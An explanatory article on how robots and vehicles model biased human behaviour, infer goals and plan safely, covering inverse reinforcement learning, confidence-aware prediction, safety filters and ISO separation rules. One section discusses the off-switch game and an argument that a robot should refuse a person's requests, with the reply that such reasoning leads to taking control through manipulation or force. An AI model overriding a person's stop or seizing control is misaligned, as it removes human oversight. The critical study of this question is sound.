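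In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five kinds of agent. A team scored if both players reached the same type of goal without colliding. The agent that took people's beliefs into account did significantly better than all the others, including one trained with a fixed model of human behaviour. In one layout, it first moved up, towards the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. The self-play agent first moved down, which did not reveal its goal, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the same goal. In a layout where most agents waited for the person to commit first, the belief-based agent had almost no advantage over self-play.

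At a doorway, a robot could stop well short of the door and move aside, so that the person sees early that it will wait. But the belief model assumes that people keep interpreting movements the same way. Yu and colleagues warn that this may change as people get used to a machine, and they have not tested the method on physical robots.

### From game scores to collisions

These studies provide good evidence that a machine's assumptions about its partner affect how well it works with real people, but much less evidence about accidents. In Overcooked, bumping into a partner only wastes a moment, so an agent that delivers 10 per cent more soup can score higher even if it collides twice as often. An agent with a high average score may also do very badly with a few people.

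The samples are also too small to detect rare failures. If an agent played once with each of 73 people and nothing went wrong, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For the merging car, the other driver's rate of failing to yield had to be below 2 per cent.

The collision rate in an experiment depends on the stakes. In one of Yu and colleagues' grid experiments, the person and the software collided in about 15.8 per cent of games, although the researchers had told people to avoid collisions. People who collided lost their points for that game. Drivers collide in far fewer than one in six encounters, so a designer can't apply this rate to a road. Comparing collision rates between agents in the same game is more useful because the stakes are equal.

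Players in these games also see the whole kitchen or grid, and their mistakes do not reflect the slow reactions of a tired driver or the limited view from a car. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes simulated partners whose limits on perception and movement come from research on human physiology. Agents trained with these partners performed as well as the strongest competing agents when tested with other programs. A study with human partners is still to come, and it should also show whether the rankings from such tests hold when people play.

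Handing over an object is closer to the physical tasks in which accidents happen, because both partners must move at the right moment. According to *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a handover policy trained by self-play can fail just because an unfamiliar partner starts moving at a different time. Training with a hidden delay in the partner's start made the policy more robust. Distracted or hurried people often start late or early, so this variation seems more relevant to injuries than a preference for tomatoes. To measure the effect on injuries, researchers would need to record unwanted contacts and their force, as well as successful handovers.

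## Inferring goals from biased behaviour

A robot that times a handover correctly can still offer the wrong tool. The right tool depends on what the person wants, which people rarely say explicitly. Inverse reinforcement learning can help by using a person's actions to infer a reward function, which assigns a score to each situation or action.

Inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires a theory of how goals lead to actions. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) uses the term forward model for such a theory. An inverse model runs it backwards, from actions to goals. A mistake about how people choose therefore leads to a mistake about what they want, as with the rental driver who stopped at a yellow light.

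### One reach, two explanations

Suppose a worker reaches across a robot arm's path to pick up a part. This saves her time worth 2 points, and the true chance that the arm injures her is 0.5 per cent. If she values avoiding an injury at $c$ points, is rational and knows the risk, she reaches only when $0.005 \times c < 2$. A robot programmed to treat her as rational and aware of the risk would therefore infer that she values avoiding an injury at less than 400 points.

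But if she would lose 1,000 points from an injury, reaching loses her 5 points on average and saves her 2. If she is otherwise choosing sensibly, she must be acting as if the chance of injury were below 0.2 per cent, as she easily might after hundreds of reaches without an accident.

The robot should respond differently in the two cases. Suppose slowing down removes the danger but wastes time worth 3 points. If an injury is as bad for her as losing 300 points, moving fast loses 1.5 points on average, so the robot should keep its speed. If an injury is as bad as losing 1,000, the average loss is 5 points, so the robot should slow down or warn her. If either figure could be right, slowing down is better as long as the higher one has a probability above 43 per cent.

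Both explanations predict that she will keep reaching, so watching her do it more won't distinguish them. A sign showing the true risk might, like the countdown timer at the yellow light. But if she still reaches, she may not mind an injury very much, or she may disbelieve the sign or think it applies to people clumsier than she is.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity remains however much the robot observes. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all her rationality and all her biases. The planner turns the reward into her policy $\pi$:

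$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They assume that the robot already knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what she would do after reading the sign. Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because for any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$.

Some of the explanations that fit the worker's behaviour are absurd. She may want nothing at all. She may be perfectly rational and earn a point for whatever she does. She may also want to waste time, and reach past the arm because she always chooses the worst action for her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, some reward function exists under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible robot could.

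When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation needs enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the absurd ones need almost nothing more. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both the goals and the planning takes only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as short as the original.

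The argument about simplicity is less secure than the basic result, which has a one-line proof. The simplicity argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer.

Nobody would build a robot that takes the absurd explanations seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that rejecting them requires assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a designer has to supply them because they can't come from the behaviour. Assuming that nobody wants to be hurt rules out the reversed explanation for our worker, but it doesn't determine whether an injury is a loss of 300 points or 1,000 to her.

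Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help to infer their goals. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, even though the call is the same. Nobody can read a worker's reasoning like code, but where she looks before she reaches may be a clue.

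### Assuming a bias or learning it

One normative assumption is that people have particular, known biases. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built software that allows for the possibility that a person has false beliefs or gives in to temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome after a delay $d$ by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers 100 dollars now. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth about 3.44 and 100 dollars in 30 days about 3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes her mind when the day comes.

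In their main example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A person who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Similarly, a worker might intend every morning to walk round the robot, but cut across its path when she gets there. Software that counts her shortcuts would infer that she doesn't mind the risk, even though she might welcome a locked gate blocking the shortcut.

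Evans and colleagues gave their software three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The software estimated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café. The reported 95 per cent margin is 7 points, but if each person answered once, 7 points is the standard error and the margin is about 14, so people may have been evenly split. The walker was a path on a diagram, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against.

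The designer still has to know which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases instead. They simulated agents with various biases moving around small maps of good and bad squares, and trained a neural network to copy how the agents planned. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps. They also assumed either that the agent plans almost optimally or that the software knows its goals on some of the maps. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that the software could then collect for the agents.

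| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from maps with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner without either aid | 2.6% |

In the last row, the software had no outside assumption and learned almost nothing useful about the goals, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. The other rows support learning the bias, but all five methods used the same neural network, which plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed the agent was optimal. It scored 97.5 per cent with an overconfident agent, which underestimates its chance of slipping into a bad square much as our worker underestimates the arm. The two successful learning methods scored 82.1 and 86.7 per cent with the same agent.

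Wrongly assuming rationality sometimes worked better than learning the bias. This favours the simple assumption, but I would not apply that result to the worker.

The agents' biases rarely kept them from reaching the best square, and the software could get a nearly perfect score by identifying that square. It didn't have to estimate exactly how bad the worst squares were, whereas the robot beside the worker has to estimate how bad an injury would be. The exact planner was also fragile, and its score fell to 8.7 per cent when the overconfident agent made random errors as well.

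### When a wrong model is worse than none

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two values that the worker might place on avoiding an injury, 300 points and 1,000 points. It models her as knowing the true risk and being noisily rational, with β at 1 per point. It therefore predicts that she will reach 62 per cent of the time if the value is 300, and about 5 per cent of the time if it is 1,000. One reach lowers the probability of the higher value from 50 per cent to 7 per cent, and a second lowers it to 0.6 per cent. If the true value is 1,000, watching her makes the robot's estimate less accurate. It also makes the robot less safe, because it would slow down at 50 per cent but keeps its speed at 7 per cent.

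The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest this danger is general. The researchers gave simulated people one bias at a time, such as optimism or short-sightedness, in small random problems with 64 possible reward functions. When the software wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its starting probabilities, so it would have done better to infer nothing.

A robot can learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour if it models the bias correctly. Suppose it is trying to infer whether an injury would cost the worker 1,000 points or 5,000. A rational worker does not reach in either case, so the robot cannot tell which cost is right. A worker who acts as if the risk were 0.1 per cent reaches if the cost is 1,000 but not if it is 5,000, so a robot that knows about her bias can tell. However, with the same bias, the robot cannot distinguish 300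 from 1,000, because she reaches in both cases. In the random problems, every kind of bias except one based on prospect theory helped at some strength.

The researchers found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible preferences. Drivers who planned well ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preferences, so the software learned almost nothing about them. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed instead went off the road to overtake. This difference gave the software about as much information as ruling out two of the four preferences, though behaviour that is easy to interpret can still be dangerous.

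Approximate models of human bias may be good enough. In many of the simulations, software that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than software that assumed noisy rationality. But a model can also have the direction of the bias wrong, as the standard correction for small probabilities did with the cup towers.

These results come from simulations and have not yet been shown in real people. The researchers explain that they can't give a volunteer a single bias, since people have a mixture of them, some of them undiscovered. Nor can they check an inferred goal against the volunteer's true one. Asking volunteers what they want doesn't solve this, because interpreting their answers also requires assumptions about their biases. Shah and colleagues used simulated agents partly for the same reason. Experimenters can pay people known amounts for each outcome, as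 in many laboratory games, but they can't decide what an injury is worth to someone. The simulations therefore show what would happen if people had exactly these biases, but they don't measure how badly a robot would misread an ordinary worker.

People also change their minds. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a mason who switches from laying bricks to putting up indoor panels when it rains, while his robot keeps mixing mortar. Their software tracks which past actions could belong to the same goal, and infers a change when no combination fits. In a cooking task with 30 recipes, it identified new goals quickly and did better than three other methods. But the method seems likely to mistake a slip for a change of goal. For example, someone making a salad who picks up chocolate may want a dessert, or may have reached for the wrong packet.

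### When a robot should obey

A robot that infers goals will sometimes receive an instruction that conflicts with its conclusions. For example, a worker may press the stop button when the robot calculates that it should carry on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem with the off-switch game, in which the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

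Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, which she knows and the robot doesn't. If she is rational, she stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone. Suppose the robot gives an 80 per cent chance that the action is worth 5 points and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 4. The robot therefore has a reason to let her keep control of the off switch.

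Human error weakens the case for waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth $4 - 6e$, so it is better than acting only if she errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is 98 per cent sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. The more confident the robot is, the less often she can err before acting becomes better than waiting, and a wrong model of people can make the robot confident without good reason. After seeing two reaches, the robot in the earlier example was 99.4 per cent sure that an injury would mean a loss of only 300 points for the worker. If she then pressed stop because the arm had come too close, the robot could well treat this as a mistake.

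According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Smitha Milli and colleagues argued that to best serve an irrational person's preferences, a robot should not blindly obey her. If a worker underestimates the danger and asks a robot arm to run at full speed while she reaches past it, the robot would serve her better by refusing.

Armstrong and Mindermann object that the same reasoning would lead the robot to take control away from her. Whenever her choices are less than perfect, a robot that maximises her reward can increase it by making her act differently, even through manipulation or force. Their mathematics doesn't represent her right to decide for herself, which they acknowledge is a problem. The robot may also have misjudged what she wants, in which case it would be wrong to refuse.

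In a workshop, a designer can avoid much of this dispute by treating requests for speed differently from requests to stop. A worker who underestimates the risk will sometimes ask for too much speed, but she will seldom press stop without a reason. The arm can therefore obey every stop and limit its speed whatever she asks. This loses some time if a nervous worker stops the arm often, and it doesn't suit a machine that can't stop safely, such as an aircraft in flight.

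A more radical answer is not to infer the worker's goals at all. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that a robot can learn a person's utility function by interacting with her only if such a function exists and the robot can identify it. They propose that machines should instead preserve people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. In their measure, someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ units of power, so eight goals count as three units. A serious hand injury would put many goals out of reach, which gives the robot a reason to slow down even without an estimate of how much the worker minds being hurt. But the proposal is still theoretical, and the robot would need a model of how people act given their goals, including their limited rationality.

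### Language models' picture of people

Large language models have learned from a huge amount of text about people, so a designer might hope to use one as the model of human choice. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking five language models from 2024 or earlier which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 of the gambling problems that Peterson and colleagues used.

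When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. Part of this gap would exist even if people made only random errors, because the researchers compared the proportion of people choosing each gamble with a rule that always picks one. But GPT-4o's predictions also had a correlation of only 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

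Liu and colleagues also tested the inverse problem, inferring what a person likes from a choice they made. GPT-4o's inferences had a 0.97 correlation with people's, seemingly because people, too, expect others to be more rational than they are. This makes the error hard to catch, because a designer who judges a model's predictions by whether they sound plausible may share its mistake.

Tests of somewhat newer models gave similar results. In one version of the "beauty contest" game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Players who all reason perfectly choose 0, but if the average is 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who expected perfect reasoning loses. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, language models often lost such games because they overestimated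 how logically their opponents would play, whether these were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested.

Companies have released much stronger models since then, and these may predict people better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models made close to rational choices, but a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't. Gambles and number games are also very different from factory work. If a robot's software used a language model to predict whether the worker would reach past the arm, the model might compare the 5 points she stands to lose with the 2 she would save, and wrongly predict that she will wait.

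## Planning safely when predictions of people are wrong

A robot's model of a worker is wrong if it predicts that she will wait for the robot's arm when she is about to reach past it. The robot's designer can improve the model, let the robot detect when its predictions fail, or have it plan for the most dangerous movement she could physically make.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three ways of handling wrong predictions would lead to different behaviour. A small drone has to cross a room where a woman is walking. Its model includes her destination but not the coffee spilled on her route, so it predicts that she will walk in a straight line. Instead, she steps round the coffee and comes close to the drone. A better model would include the spill. A drone that tracked its own errors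 would widen its predictions once she turned. A drone that planned for the worst case would avoid every place she could reach in time, whether or not there was a spill.

Improving the model gives the most accurate predictions in the cases the designer thought of. Mapping the spill doesn't help the robot predict how people will walk around an unmapped box. Similarly, a prospect theory model fitted to people's choices in one task can still fail in the next. A robot can also refine its model while it works, but Fisac and colleagues point out that it may overfit because it has limited sensors and little data about the person in front of it. For example, their drone can learn which of several known destinations someone is walking to, but not that she is pacing while on the phone.

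### Reading β as confidence in the model

In the noisily rational model, the rationality coefficient β usually describes the person. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. For example, a woman who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but her path is irrational under a drone's model if the spill is missing from its map. A low β then means only that the model explains her movements badly, and the robot does not need to determine whether the cause is a spill, a phone call or a bias.

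The drone first gives each possible step a value, which is higher the shorter the total route to her goal would be. The exponential formula turns these values into probabilities for any given β. The drone considers about ten values of β and holds a probability $b_t(\beta)$ for each. When it sees her take step $u_t$ from position $x_t$, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta')\, b_t(\beta')}.$$

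Suppose there are only three steps she can take and two possible values of β.

| Step | Value | Probability if β = 3 | Probability if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 95.0% | 40.2% |
| Slightly to one side | −1 | 4.7% | 32.9% |
| Sharp turn | −2 | 0.24% | 26.9% |

The drone starts with a 90 per cent probability that β is 3. It therefore expects a sharp turn with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.0024 + 0.1 \times 0.269$, or about 3 per cent. If she does turn sharply, the probability of the low β becomes

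$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.269}{0.9 \times 0.0024 + 0.1 \times 0.269} \approx 0.93.$$

One step has raised the probability of the low β from 10 per cent to about 93 per cent, and the predicted chance of another sharp turn from about 3 per cent to 25 per cent. Confidence returns more slowly, since she would have to walk straight on for six steps before the probability of the low β fell below 10 per cent again.

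To predict where she will be, the drone starts from her present position, assigns a probability to each possible next step, and repeats this from each position she might reach. The predicted positions form a narrow streak towards her goal when β is high and spread out in all directions when it is low. The drone weights these two forecasts by its current belief about β.

The planner then checks each point on a possible flight path. It adds up the probability of every position where the person would be close enough for a collision, and rejects the point if the total is above 1 per cent. The real drone may stray from its planned path, so the distance that counts as too close includes an extra margin. Fisac and colleagues calculate this margin with FaSTrack, which finds in advance the furthest the drone can drift from its plan.

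The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. If a path has a 1 per cent risk at each of ten moments, the total risk could be from 1 to 10 per cent, depending on how much the dangers overlap. Fisac and colleagues use the highest risk at any one moment as the risk for the whole path, and acknowledge that this is optimistic. They argue that the drone keeps replanning, so it can leave a path when the risk rises. This helps less if the person is faster than the robot. Their planner allowed the drone only 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the woman walked at about 1 metre per second.

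### The drone tests

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a drone flying through the same space. They compared their method with two others, one that kept confidence in the drone's model high (β fixed at 10) and one that kept it very low (β fixed at 0.05). For each method, they measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its target.

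When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well. When people had to avoid the coffee, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which both came closer to people. In the last set of walks, people went to two known goals and then to one unknown to the drones. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

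The method improved safety in one of the three situations and speed in two. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a measured test. The walkers' movements were recorded, so they could not respond to the simulated drone. The walkers were also avoiding a spill or changing destination, not making the kinds of error that psychologists study.

The drone with almost no trust in its model came closer to people than the one that adjusted its trust. One possible reason is that a drone with low confidence in its model can still underestimate the chance that people will go far. At a β near zero, the model assumes that a person picks a new direction at random at every step. Someone who takes nine one-metre steps that way typically ends up about three metres from where she started. If she instead walks nine metres straight towards a goal the drone doesn't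 know about, she ends up where the model gives her almost no chance of being.

### What the update misses

The drone can learn from a person's deviation from its prediction only after the deviation has happened. When a walker first turns sharply, the drone may still have time to move away, but a car that has begun to turn left across traffic has little time to respond once it detects that the oncoming driver is not braking.

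A long run of normal behaviour can make this worse. If the woman in the example walks straight on for ten steps, the probability of the low β falls from 10 per cent to about 1 in 50,000. A sharp turn then raises it only to 0.2 per cent, which is too low to make the drone more cautious. It would take three sharp turns in a row to do that. To avoid this, Fisac and colleagues move the probabilities slightly back towards equality after each observation, so that old evidence counts for less. The designer has to choose how fast that happens, because a drone that discounts old evidence too quickly will be overcautious around everyone.

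The method also assumes that people do not react to the robot. If the woman steps aside to let the drone pass, her detour looks irrational, and the drone becomes more cautious even though she has made room for it. Fisac and colleagues consider the assumption safe because the drone's plan does not depend on her getting out of the way. That is reasonable for people who avoid or ignore the robot, but not for someone who steps in front of it because she knows it will swerve.

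The error most relevant to biased behaviour is one in which the person's actions fit the model until the last moment. A driver who is reading a message may hold his lane and speed just as an attentive driver would. A car that tracked β would become more and more confident in its model of him, including its prediction that he will brake for the red light. Similarly, the worker who underestimates the robot arm reaches for her part by the most direct route. Her movement looks rational to a robot that predicts hand movements from a person's goals, so the robot's confidence does not indicate whether she has noticed the arm.

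### A faster version in a crowded room

The early versions were slow to compute, so the robots moved slowly and dealt with at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each walker gets a goal and a β drawn from the robot's current beliefs, then takes random steps according to the formula. The walkers' final positions approximate the forecast. A graphics processor can move all the walkers at once, so the robot can update its forecast for one person about 125 times a second.

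Lu and colleagues report that their program runs 300 times faster on a graphics processor, but this compares it with an unoptimised version on an ordinary processor. An optimised version on the same ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds to predict ten steps, about 29 times as long as the 0.008 seconds on the graphics processor. The gain still matters, because a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot moving towards them at 1 metre per second get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second.

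They tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked to randomly chosen places. With five people present, the robot updated its forecasts 11 times a second and averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it updated them 45 times a second and reached 1.1 metres per second.

The robot had near misses with people, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. They do not report how many near misses there were, and they tested no other method for comparison, so the test shows that the robot could work at this speed but not how safe it was. Its planner was also more permissive than the 2018 one. It heavily penalised a path only if the chance of a collision at some point reached 10 per cent, and if it found no clear path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept following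 its previous path.

At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because their possible positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that anyone standing still would not suddenly move off fast. That got the robot moving again, but its forecast no longer included sudden starts, which are among the most dangerous things a person close to the robot can do. They also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, an effect the model still does not represent.

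### Planning for anything the person could do

Worst-case planning replaces the forecast with a reachable set, which contains every position a person could occupy at a given time. If she can walk at up to $v$ metres per second, then after $t$ seconds she is within a circle of radius $vt$ around her starting point. The calculation doesn't depend on her goal or on β, so no bias can make it wrong as long as she can't move faster than $v$.

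Reachable sets grow quickly. The room in the drone study was 3.66 metres square, so a person who starts in the middle and walks at 1 metre per second could be anywhere except the corners after two seconds. A drone that had to avoid that whole area would rarely cross the room.

It doesn't have to, because it can respond to what she does on the way. What matters is whether the machine will still have a safe response available, whatever she does next. Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in situation $x$, such as the distance to the nearest person, with a negative number for a collision. Then the worst-case margin from now on is

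$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{a^M} \min_{a^H} V\big(f(x, a^M, a^H)\big)\Big\},$$

where $a^M$ is the machine's action, $a^H$ the person's and $f$ gives the next situation. The machine chooses the action that keeps the margin as large as possible, and the person is assumed to choose whatever makes it smallest. If $V(x)$ is zero or more, the machine can avoid a collision indefinitely. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour needs 78 metres to stop under firm braking. With a stationary truck 70 metres ahead and no room to steer round it, the car has not hit anything yet, but $V$ is already negative.

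A safety filter is software that uses this kind of check to override unsafe actions. Bajcsy and Fisac divide it into a fallback policy designed only to avoid disaster, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the next action, and a rule for changing the action if it would not. The rest of the machine's software can use any model of people. If that model is wrong, the machine may waste time, but the filter should prevent a collision.

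### The separation distance for industrial robots

Factories use a simple version of this idea called speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot must stay far enough from people to stop before anyone can touch it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), from the international standards body, is the current edition of part 2 of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots at their place of work. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition of the standard took over the distance formulas from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and put them in a binding annex. The formula in that specification is

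$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while stopping. $C$ allows for how far a hand can get before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, respectively.

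*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives sample values for a small arm. It moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. The allowance $C$ is 8 centimetres and each measurement error is 2. The paper assumes that the person moves at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small. If the arm slows down evenly, the distance in centimetres is

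$$S_p = 18.4 + 2.4 + 2.25 + 8 + 2 + 2 \approx 35.$$

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed human speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the speeds in ISO 13855, a standard for positioning sensors such as light curtains, as 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. The required distance rises to 53 centimetres at 1.6 metres per second and to 63 centimetres at 2. If the designer had allowed only 35 centimetres and someone walked straight at the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the two would collide, because together they would cover 41 centimetres before the arm stopped. So even this rule relies on a model of the person, though a much simpler one than a theory of how people make choices.

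The rule also depends on knowing how quickly the machine can stop. A humanoid robot's stopping time is hard to guarantee because it varies with the robot's balance and where it is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person, and a sudden stop can make it fall. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events with humanoids. The most common type, with 18 cases, was a fall onto a person, and another 6 cases involved stopping or restarting. Half of the events came from online videos, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often such events happen in factories.

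If the person and the robot are both moving, they may get much closer while the robot brakes, so measuring the current distance isn't enough. The filter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest distance they will reach during the stop and acts on that prediction. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant for this short time and relies on the allowance $C$ to cover jerkier movements.

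### When a robot stops too often

Designers can turn the separation rule round to find how fast a robot may move at a given distance $S$, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If the robot can slow down at a rate $a$, and $C$ covers all the measurement errors, the formula above gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h.$$

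Suppose a person moves at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 10 centimetres. When they are 2 metres apart, the robot may move at up to 1.39 metres per second. The limit falls to 0.69 metres per second at 1 metre and 0.25 at 50 centimetres. At 26 centimetres, the robot must stand still.

Suppose someone works all day at a bench 50 centimetres from a robot arm. She never walks into it, but the arm has to move at 0.25 metres per second in case she does. If it could otherwise work at 1 metre per second, every movement takes four times as long.

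People may respond by switching the protection off, blocking a sensor or standing where it doesn't detect them. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) mentions an example from ordinary cars. Lane-keeping systems reduce lane departures, but some make the car bounce between the markings, and some drivers switch them off for that reason. There is much less evidence about how often workers do the same with robot arms.

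A less strict safety filter can prevent more accidents if fewer people switch it off. Suppose a filter prevents 99 per cent of accidents when it is on, but stops the machine so often that a fifth of users disable it. It prevents about 79 per cent of accidents overall, assuming those users face the same risks as everyone else. A filter that prevents only 90 per cent, but that 98 per cent of users keep on, prevents about 88 per cent overall.

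Factories reduce the number of stops by slowing the robot gradually as people approach. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning zone and an inner protective zone. The robot slows as someone crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. The paper proposes tracking where people actually stand, redrawing the zones to suit, and comparing the old and new layouts on cost, working speed and floor space. This could remove many needless stops. But the new layout also relies on a prediction that people will keep standing in the same places, and they may move once the robot works faster.

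Another remedy is to exclude very unlikely human actions from the worst case the machine plans for. A car might plan for an oncoming driver who brakes late but not for one who swerves across the road on purpose. Bajcsy and Fisac describe several attempts to set such limits from data or from models of how people plan. These limits reduce excessive caution, but the protection fails if someone does what the designer excluded.

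### A filter that corrects human drivers

A filter can also override the person instead of the machine's software. Oh and colleagues built one for a racing simulator, where drivers often brake too late or turn too sharply. The filter checks only what the car will do, so it does not depend on why a driver makes a mistake.

They used reinforcement learning to estimate the safety margin, measured as the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever was smaller. $Q(x, u)$ is the smallest margin the car will have if the driver takes action $u$ now and the filter does its best from then on. $V(x)$ is the same figure if the filter also chooses the current action. The filter looks for the action closest to the driver's own for which

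$$Q(x, u) \ge \gamma V(x),$$

with $\gamma$ set at 0.7. If the best possible margin is 10 metres, for example, the driver's next action may reduce it to 7 but no further. The filter therefore starts with small corrections well before the limit. A conventional last-resort filter does nothing until the margin is about to reach zero, then takes over completely.

The researchers recruited 83 participants at a university. Each drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), and then for five more minutes without help. The researchers told everyone that they might be getting help from an AI, so that this belief alone would not explain a difference between the groups.

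Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. They failed and left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. The smooth filter intervened more than the last-resort filter (30.3 per cent of driving time against 19.7), but its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers felt more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-resort one, and not significantly less in control than drivers with no filter. This also matters for safety, because people are less likely to switch off a system they barely notice.

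The evidence that the filter prevented collisions was weaker, since they were rarer with it but not significantly so. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they did not train the filter against an opponent who was trying to cause a crash. The filter did not control the opponent, whether a person or a program, so such an opponent could always swerve into the driver's car. A filter that allowed for this would have made overtaking impossible.

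The filter also has no mathematical guarantee, because its margins are learned estimates. When the researchers used only those estimates to find the closest safe action, the results were unsatisfactory, so they had to restrict the search to blends of the driver's action and the fallback's.

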